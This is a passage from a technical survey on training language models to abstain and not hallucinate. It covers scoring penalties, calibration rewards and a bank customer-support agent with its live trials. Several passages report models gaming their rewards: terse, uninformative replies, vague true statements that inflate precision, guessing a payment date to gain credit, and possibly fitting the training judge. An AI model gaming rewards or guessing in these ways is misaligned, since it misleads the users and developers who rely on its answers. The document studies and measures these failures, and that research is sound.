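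If we pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, this margin is higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, which Nguyen and colleagues call a failure of control rather than of knowledge. They traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

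Their own figures suggest that control is only part of the problem. The models also declined 32% of the questions they should have answered, which a general bias toward answering wouldn't produce. When the researchers strengthened the components that favor abstention, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but refused more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). The two changes are about the same size, as we would expect if the models became more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

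A small classifier that read the individual components did better, making the right decision 81.4% of the time, up from 69.2%. It cut needless refusals from 32% to 12.7%, but the reported averages imply that about a quarter of the unanswerable questions would still have received an answer. The models therefore contain more information about whether a question can be answered than their behavior reflects, and using that information mainly reduced needless refusals.

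Naboulsi found a related signal in one of his models. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations ranked a fake citation above a real one 89% of the time on questions it hadn't seen, while a classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The signal could help developers catch fake citations, but it doesn't show that the model represents them as fake. Nguyen and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning weakened the tendency to abstain or it was already weak after pretraining.

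## Giving credit for "I don't know"

If models have more information about what they don't know than their answers show, a better scoring rule might get them to use it. In the SimpleQA comparison described earlier, even a small penalty for errors put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. The table applies larger penalties to slightly different results published in 2025 by Kalai and colleagues, who called the GPT-5 model gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last three columns give the score per 100 questions if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 0, 1 or 3 points.

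| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither model does well when a wrong answer loses a full point. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it tried to answer, just short of the 50% needed to break even, so a model that never answered would score higher.

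### Telling the model the penalty

A hidden penalty for wrong answers can change how models rank, but models can't adapt their answers to a penalty that isn't disclosed to them. Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose "open rubric" questions, which state how they will be scored. For example, a prompt might state that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing. This is equivalent to deducting 3 points for a wrong answer when a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They want developers to add such rules to the main benchmarks, because another specialized hallucination test would have little influence beside them.

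They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025, with and without a stated rule, using rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell shows the average score per question without the check and then with it:

| Model | Penalty 0, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 0, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
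|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Ordinary accuracy, in the first column, makes the check look worse. The penalty in the second column corrects that, even when the model isn't told about the penalty. In the third column, the rule told models never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers, and the gains there come from that different technique.

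Stating the grading rule also changed the models' answers. Without the check, Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 because the prompt told it how the grader would treat errors and abstentions. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for its best guess, so an ordinary accuracy table had understated its knowledge relative to models that guess without being asked.

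The same thing happened with GPT-5-mini. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, its abstentions fell from 63.2% of the questions to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. By those figures, it got only about 9% of the additional questions it answered right, so abstaining had been the right choice on most of them.

At penalties of 3 and 9, the four leading models abstained more often, but without the check they all scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, although the prompt had in effect told it to answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%. The models may have overestimated their chances or failed to apply the rule, and the scores alone don't show which.

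A more basic objection is that users rarely say how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and note that a test with no stated rule is closer to real use. The harm also varies, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less damage than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. Testing at several penalties avoids having to choose one, but it doesn't settle how cautious a model should be when it hasn't been told the stakes. An answer like "probably 1987, but I'm not sure" also doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories of right, wrong and abstained.

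### A fixed reward for abstaining

A developer who trains on such scores has to choose a reward for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested several values with GRPO in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" a fixed reward r. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining, on average, if p is above (1 + r)/2.

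They trained two small open-weight models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers plus an "I don't know" option. The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
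|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

A random choice among four answers is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess was worth as much as abstaining, and both models stopped abstaining. When the reward was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which was more cautious than the reward justified. Answering was worth more than abstaining if Granite was right over 65% of the time, and with a reward of 0 it had been right on about 71% of the questions it still answered. GRPO may have made this collapse hard to reverse, since the model learns nothing from a group made up entirely of abstentions.

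Qwen kept answering at 0.3 and was right on 82% of the questions it attempted. But before training, without the option to abstain, it had answered 67.5% of all questions correctly. It therefore lost nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

A reward that works on one dataset can fail on another. On open-ended math problems, Granite trained with an abstention reward of −0.25 never abstained. It had almost never abstained before training, and GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model produces. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. After further training with an abstention reward of 0, it abstained on 7% of the medical questions and 96% of the math problems.

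Another version of the fine-tuning assigned "I don't know" to 30% of the questions at random. On math, the resulting model got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Before any training, it had gotten 54% wrong. The model that never learned to abstain got 66% right and 34% wrong, and it would score higher at any penalty for wrong answers below about 4.

Wei and colleagues had better results with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This reward works well with GRPO. The average reward in a group of sampled answers is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group, so an abstention is above average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The group therefore gives a rough estimate of how likely the model is to be right when it answers, and the update favors abstaining if that estimate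 is below 50%.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The model in the third row was fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to training questions it had failed in all 256 attempts.

| Training | From memory: right / wrong / abstained | With documents: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
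| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

When answering from memory, the last two models abstained about equally often, but the one trained with the three-valued reward answered 11 percentage points more of the questions correctly. It was evidently much better at choosing when to abstain. One possible reason is that the labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning, while GRPO keeps scoring its current answers.

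When the model answered from memory, training with the three-valued reward led to 5.7 percentage points fewer right answers than the right-or-wrong reward, and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.13 times the credit for a right one, or 0.27 times when the model has documents. The loss of accuracy was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 18.6% of questions correctly from memory with the three-valued reward, 28.6% with the right-or-wrong reward and 22.7% with no training.

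### Answers that mix known and unknown details

These rewards treat a response as either an answer or an abstention, which doesn't suit a biography or a news summary. A model may know a chemist's nationality and main discovery but not her birthday. If it replies "I don't know", it withholds what it does know. If it writes the biography and the grader checks only the main facts, the model can invent a birthday without penalty.

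*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), which gives one reward for the whole response. A checking model compares the response with passages from web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Suppose a biography has nine details that are each 98% likely to pass and a birthday that is 40% likely to pass. If the chances are independent, the biography passes 33% of the time with the birthday and 83% of the time without it.

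Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, with this reward. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so each biography had about 16 fewer incorrect claims. The researchers used different models to check claims in training and in testing, so the result probably isn't a quirk of one checker.

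The same reward taught the model to abstain on short questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, it abstained on 55.2% after training. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model hadn't lost knowledge.

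Binary RAR gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer because an abstention contradicts nothing. This puts the correctness threshold at 100%, so a model that maximized this reward alone would answer only when certain. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps it answering. When that penalty was too weak, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative responses. How often the model abstains therefore depends partly on the strength of the drift penalty, which has no simple relation to how harmful an error is. Even the successful model was still wrong on about 60% of the PopQA questions it attempted. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −9 per 100 questions, far above its −51 before training but still below the 0 that a model would score by never answering.

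The researchers also tried rewarding the model for the share of its claims that the web pages supported. Across two tests with long answers, this cut the share of incorrect claims from 61.9% to 40.6%, nearly as much as Binary RAR, which reached 37.5%. But the model could raise its score by making true statements that were vague or irrelevant. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, while with Binary RAR it fell only to 53.9%.

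Binary RAR doesn't compare the response with a reference text, so matching an unavailable fact in one earns no credit. But because the checker flags only contradictions, an invented detail also passes if no web page mentions the subject. A made-up age for the cyclist on Mill Road would get full credit unless one of the pages gave the real age. The method should work best on well-documented subjects, and Chen and colleagues excluded training prompts for which they found fewer than three web pages.

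### Scoring the model's stated confidence

Another approach has the model always answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

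p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. The average score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the hospital example, on average, "St Mary's, 40% confident" scores 0.16, "the Royal, 30% confident" scores 0.09, and "St Mary's, 100% confident" scores −0.20.

Damani and colleagues prove that the reward works with any honest scoring rule whose penalties are suitably bounded. The logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has no limit on its penalty. If it replaced the Brier term, "St Mary's, 40% confident" would earn about −0.27 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0. Whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right, the model would do better to give one it knows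 is wrong.

RLCR is also closely related to the open rubric. Suppose a grader picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. If q is below t, the grader treats the response as an abstention worth t. Otherwise, it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is ½ plus half the RLCR reward, so RLCR in effect trains the model for every possible penalty at once. A developer can choose the threshold afterward, perhaps 90% for medical questions and 0% for a quiz game.

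For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues took 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, but still graded against the original answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a right-or-wrong reward or RLCR and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

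| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model with 63% accuracy would have an error of 0.37 if it always gave 100% confidence. RLCR nearly eliminated the error while losing less than a point of accuracy. Prompting the other model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

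The benefit carried over only partly to other datasets, where the calibration error was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The model also sometimes gave conflicting answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA. The RLCR model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong is perfectly calibrated if it always states 0% confidence. Some readers would ignore a low stated confidence, so an application may still need to withhold those answers. For example, a news summary that says "a cyclist, 34 (3% confident)" is no better than one that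 leaves out the age.

### How often leading models guess

Leading models still differ widely in how they treat questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by a firm that benchmarks AI models, uses three measures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

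net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The share of all answers that are false can be much lower, and the two are easy to confuse. The table converts some of the results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The figures for wrong answers, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, are calculated from the definitions.

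| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but it still guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

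Net scores have improved a lot since the test began. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Carbon scored 54 on a version from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

The net score uses a penalty of 1, and the size of the penalty affects the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra in September, on the older questions. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra had 63% and 51%. With no penalty, Astra would lead by 13 points. With a penalty of 3, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6, calculated from these figures.

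The hallucination rate can also mislead. Suppose two models each answer 10 out of 100 questions wrong. The one that gets 50 right has a rate of 20%, and the one that gets 90 right has a rate of 100%. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the September and October results, after the firm had dropped some questions, added others and corrected faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. Faulty questions may have accounted for a larger share of Argon's errors because it made so few.

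Kalai and colleagues want the main leaderboards to stop rewarding guesses, and this has started to happen. Since October, Artificial Analysis (2026) has based 10% of its headline Intelligence Index on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% on avoiding hallucination. Accuracy has twice the weight, but this part of the index still discourages weak guesses. If the 5% is based on one minus the hallucination rate, an extra guess raises Carbon's score only if it is more than about 58% likely to be right. For Claude Opus 5.5, which has fewer unanswered questions to dilute its errors, the threshold is about 84%.

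## A customer-support agent trained on human operators' replies

Giving credit for abstaining makes guessing less attractive but leaves the reference unchanged. Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech changed the reference. They were building an agent to answer questions about a bank's referral program, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends, and had thousands of past replies by human operators. The operators could open internal records that the agent couldn't, so a correct reply might include a payment date the agent had no way to find.

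The agent reads the conversation up to the customer's latest message. Its seven tools look up the customer's applications and offers and search a knowledge base of program rules, but they can't change anything. The agent then answers, asks a question, hands the conversation to an operator, or returns the customer to general support.

### Checking the operators' replies

The researchers checked the replies with Walker, a program built on GPT-5.2. Walker splits each reply into single factual claims and questions, then searches the knowledge base and the recorded results of the agent's tools for support. It labels each item supported, partially supported or not found, and records where the support is.

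In the final round, Walker checked 8,680 claims in 2,760 replies. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims or questions. Replies averaged about three claims, and by these figures, those with something unresolved averaged nearly two unverified claims. Much of what the operator said in those replies was unavailable to the agent.

About 1,130 of the unverified claims depended on missing or unclear customer data, such as which application a bonus belonged to. About 580 stated general rules that weren't in the knowledge base. The remaining 480 concerned how support handles cases, for example whether it can reconsider a decision.

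The researchers tuned Walker to miss few gaps, even if that meant more false alarms. On 100 test examples, 66% of the gaps it flagged were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates hold for the whole set, about 18% of the operators' claims were unavailable to the agent, rather than the 25% that Walker flagged. A false alarm does little harm in training, because the agent only loses credit for repeating a fact it could have found. A missed gap is worse, because the agent is then rewarded for guessing, but at the same rates this would affect only 2% to 3% of the claims that Walker accepted.

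Manual review suggested that operators had made errors in at most about 5% of the examples inspected, so most of the unverified claims were probably true.

### Using unverified claims to find missing information

An unverified claim also points to information the agent may need. Walker grouped claims that revealed the same gap, and an editor reviewed each group with five examples. The editor searched the company's documents for the missing information and, if it wasn't there, asked the responsible team.

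In one case, Walker found no support for a claim that a status would update within 96 hours. The editor added the rule to the knowledge base, so the agent could access it and the claim could stay in the reference. Gaps in customer data went to developers as requests for better tools.

Over several rounds, the knowledge base grew from about 34,000 tokens to 47,000. The share of claims and questions with full support rose from 60.0% in a pilot to 75.9%, although the researchers also changed Walker's instructions and used different replies in each round. The editing took an estimated five days, and the tools took about a week. About half of the remaining unverified claims concerned customer data, some of which is still available only to operators.

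*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a system in which human support agents add missing information while they serve customers. The agents know where a fact came from, which Walker has to work out afterward. But Walker can go through old conversations without taking up operators' time.

### Rewarding coverage and precision

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations. The model wrote eight responses to each conversation, and GPT-5.5 compared and scored them. GPT-5.5 checked precision against the evidence the agent retrieved and measured coverage of either all the operator's claims or only the verified ones.

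Suppose a customer asks when a bonus will arrive. The operator gives three facts that the agent can look up and adds that the payment will go out on Friday, which only an internal record shows. If the scores were exact shares, three possible answers would earn the following:

| Reward | The three supported facts | The same, plus a guess of "Friday" | Only one supported fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all claims | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
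| Coverage of verified claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1 with coverage of all claims | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| F1 with coverage of verified claims | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Coverage of verified claims neither rewards nor penalizes "Friday". The agent can add any number of invented details without lowering its score, so cleaning the reference isn't enough. Precision alone penalizes the guess but gives a nearly empty answer full marks.

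The measured results follow this pattern. The test set contained 500 conversations that the bank's old bot had failed to handle alone. Intent match is the share of all outcomes that meet the customer's need. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers in which a GPT-5.5 judge found an unsupported claim, distorted evidence or a broken response rule, so it covers more than fabrication.

| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Conversations answered in text |
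|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Coverage of all claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| F1 with coverage of all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| F1 with coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

Rewarding only coverage made the model worse than it was before training, even with verified targets. When the reward was F1, removing the unverified claims from the targets cut the hallucination rate by 6.6 points, and the agent answered just as often. Intent match fell by 4.3 points, perhaps because some of the removed claims contained what the customer wanted to know.

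The researchers don't report how many times they trained each variant, so it is uncertain how much of the 6.6-point difference comes from the change of reference. If each rate comes from one pass through the test set, it is based on about 406 answers. The 95% interval for the difference is then about 0 to 13 points, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

Retraining adds further variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports that a model's benchmark score varied by 7.7 points across three fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 7.7 points on math tests across three GRPO runs. Those tasks differ from customer support, but a 6.6-point gap between two single runs could be largely chance. The gap's direction is more believable than its size, because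 removing unverified claims also lowered the rate by 5.7 points when coverage was the whole reward.

### Similar results elsewhere

Earlier studies also counted only supportable claims. PARENT did so for biographies written from tables, and *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) did so for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The 2024 paper calls the extra coverage a model can gain by stating reference claims that the documents don't contain "recall gamification". If the documents support none of the reference's claims, the right response is to decline.

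In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) applied a similar filter to a model's knowledge. They sampled eight answers to each question from a model before training and kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, which gave them a checklist of facts the model could already produce. When they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model only for matching the checklist and not contradicting it, its score for the number of correct facts rose from 0.61 to 0.73 on one test, but precision slipped from 0.69 to 0.67. Rewarding only truthfulness raised precision to 0.79 with little gain in correct facts, and on another test the score for correct facts fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Using both rewards gave the best balance.

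A reward for precision can also encourage irrelevant facts, as the Binary RAR paper reports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by adding a reward for relevance. A judge then preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons, up from 43.5% when only precision was rewarded. Training still raised precision from 45.0% to 68.1%.

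In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce this method, but precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. They used a tenth of the original training, so the failure is weak evidence against the method. They did confirm the relevance problem, since 36% of the biographies contained true but off-topic claims.

### The final reward

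Stoianov and colleagues kept the verified targets and changed the rest of the reward in stages. The final version is

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) · (1 − 0.6v) · w.

Here p is precision, c is coverage of the verified claims, and q is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved, or 0 if the conversation required none. The researchers added q because agents trained with F1 had nearly stopped searching. Because q is multiplied by p, a search earns little if the answer ignores the evidence.

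The penalty v runs from 0 to 1. It combines a measure of how badly the answer misses the customer's need with ten checks based on professional assessors' comments on 674 answers. For example, the assessors noticed that the agent confused the sender of an invitation with the friend who received it. The factor w lowers the reward for overlong or malformed output.

The core of the formula is p(0.3 + 0.7c), where p is precision and c is coverage. It replaces F1 because F1 rewards precision only slightly when coverage is low. At a coverage of 0.2, doubling precision from 0.5 to 1 raises F1 only from 0.29 to 0.33, but raises p(0.3 + 0.7c) from 0.22 to 0.44.

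The reward also caps c at how well the answer meets the customer's need, which can restore the incentive to guess that counting only verified claims would normally remove. Suppose the agent gives all three supported facts about the bonus, but the judge rates an answer without a date as meeting only half the need. Leaving aside the search term, the reward is 0.62. If the agent guesses "Friday" and the judge then rates the need as met, the reward rises to 0.75.

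The researchers included an exception that reduces this problem. The limit on c doesn't apply if a simple rule detects an honest refusal of a request that the agent can't answer. If the rule detects the refusal, an agent that gives the three facts and says it can't see the payment date would earn 0.96. This works like abstention credit for one part of an answer.

The table shows how the results changed as the researchers developed the reward, starting from F1 with verified coverage:

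| Change to the reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Conversations answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Credit for relevant searches added | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Score for following the response rules added | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| F1 replaced by the new core | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Rule score replaced by the penalty v | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
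| Penalties for long or malformed output added | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The hallucination rate fell by 30.5 points from the 39.1% for F1 with all claims, and verified coverage accounts for 6.6 of those points, or about a fifth. The largest drop, 9.5 points, came from the score for following rules. Part of that drop is unrelated to unavailable facts, because the judge also counts broken rules as hallucinations. For example, an agent that tells an invited friend how much the inviter will earn breaks a disclosure rule, even though its records support the amount. The size of each drop may depend on the order in which the researchers made the changes.

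### Imitating a teacher or the operators

The researchers compared the final agent with models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The main comparison model learned from GPT-5.5's replies rather than operators'. To train it, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on past conversations, had it criticize and revise its drafts, discarded the conversations in which a judge flagged its answer, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the remaining 8,178.

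| Training | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Conversations answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-5.5's conversations | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT on rewritten operator replies | 23.7% | 55.2% | 74.6% |
| GRPO with a reward for matching operators' templates | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| GRPO with the final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The hallucination rate covers only text answers, and the final agent gave many more of them than the model trained with SFT on GPT-5.5's conversations. Flagged answers made up about 8.2% of all conversations for the SFT model and 7.6% for the final agent, while unflagged answers made up 52% and 81%. However, the final agent's outcomes met the customer's need less often.

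The judge found claims from outside the agent's evidence, the kind of error closest to fabrication, in 6.0% of the SFT model's answers and 0.8% of the final agent's. Distortions of the evidence fell less, from 10.2% to 8.0%. In an example the researchers constructed, an agent reads that a status updates within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. Better search results don't prevent such mistakes. When the researchers gave the final agent the right passages for 207 conversations, its hallucination rate only fell from 8.3% to 8.2%.

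GPT-5.5 scored the answers during training and also judged the finished models, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using different models as judges in training and testing. In *Autorubric* (2026), a gain of 0.039 under the training judge shrank to 0.023 under another judge, though the second test also used new responses.

Two checks reduce this concern about the comparison with SFT. The final agent also had a lower hallucination rate than the SFT model under three other judge models, although the rates were only 1.5% and 4.5% with Kimi K3 as the judge. Human assessors who didn't know which model they were reviewing found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the SFT model's live answers and 0.6% of the final agent's. The study reports no such checks for the two F1 rewards.

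Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of judge and the source of evidence can change factuality scores more than the training method does. The evidence for the bank's agent is a fixed set of documents and records, so a claim's label doesn't depend on what a web search happens to return.

SFT on the operators' replies did much worse. A model first rewrote each reply in the operator's style, using only supported claims, but the trained agent met the customer's need in just 55.2% of conversations. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that the rewriting sometimes removed the fact the customer had asked for. For example, if the useful part of a reply is a payment date, the reply may still be accurate without it but no longer help the customer. In Adams and colleagues' study of hospital records, rewriting raised coverage of the supported content, but coverage doesn't measure whether a summary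 still meets its reader's need.

The rewritten replies may also have included claims that the agent had no evidence for. The checker compared claims with the whole knowledge base and all of the customer's records, not just what the agent had looked up in that conversation, so a rewritten reply could teach the agent to state a rule it hadn't retrieved. The final reward avoids this by measuring precision against the agent's own evidence. The study doesn't report a model trained on the original replies, so we can't tell whether rewriting helped or hurt.

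The researchers also tried keeping the form of the operators' replies while removing their specific facts. They sorted the conversations into 15 scenarios and wrote an answer template for each, with placeholders for details such as amounts and deadlines. They then rewarded answers for matching the template's structure and tone and for meeting the customer's need. A judge guided by the templates preferred this agent's answers to the final agent's in 74.2% of comparisons, but this agent did worse with customers.

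### The live trials

For nine days, the bank randomly assigned 19,118 customers to its old rule-based bot or one of four new agents. Assessors counted critical errors in 800 conversations with each model the researchers had trained.

| Agent | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer, compared with the old bot | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | – | – |
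| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| SFT on GPT-5.5's conversations | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO with the template reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO with the final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

Similarity to the operators' replies was a poor guide to usefulness, even though the judge for the comparisons agreed fairly well with human raters. Intent match didn't predict the outcome either. The SFT model scored nearly nine points higher on it than the final agent but closed slightly fewer conversations. The 4.3-point drop in intent match with verified coverage may therefore matter less than it seems, but the trial included neither F1 model.

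A second trial compared the old bot and the final agent over eight days, with about 17,500 conversations each. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. Some conversations close because customers give up, but the share of customers who contacted the bank again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that the final agent solved more problems. Average satisfaction fell from 4.45 to 4.38, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

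The treatment of references accounts for little of the gain over the old bot. GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations in the first trial without training on the operators' replies, so most of the improvement probably came from replacing a fixed dialogue tree with an agent that could search documents and records. Walker contributed too, because the operators' unverified claims had helped improve those documents and tools. The training gave the bank a smaller model that it could run itself and that closed nearly the same share of conversations as GPT-5.5.

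All of this evidence comes from training one base model for one narrow service, at one company and in one language. The agent could look things up but not change a customer's account, so the results don't show how it would handle requests that require action. Another company could use the same method only if it had kept the rules and customer records that its agent could have seen at the time of each old reply. Without them, nobody could tell which of the operator's claims the agent could have looked up.

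## Learning from a teacher that has seen the solution

The bank's operators could open records that the agent couldn't, an imbalance nobody had planned. On-policy self-distillation deliberately creates one by showing the reference solution to the teacher but not to the student. The student never has to reproduce the reference, and no grader compares the student's answer with it, so the reference affects the student only through the teacher.

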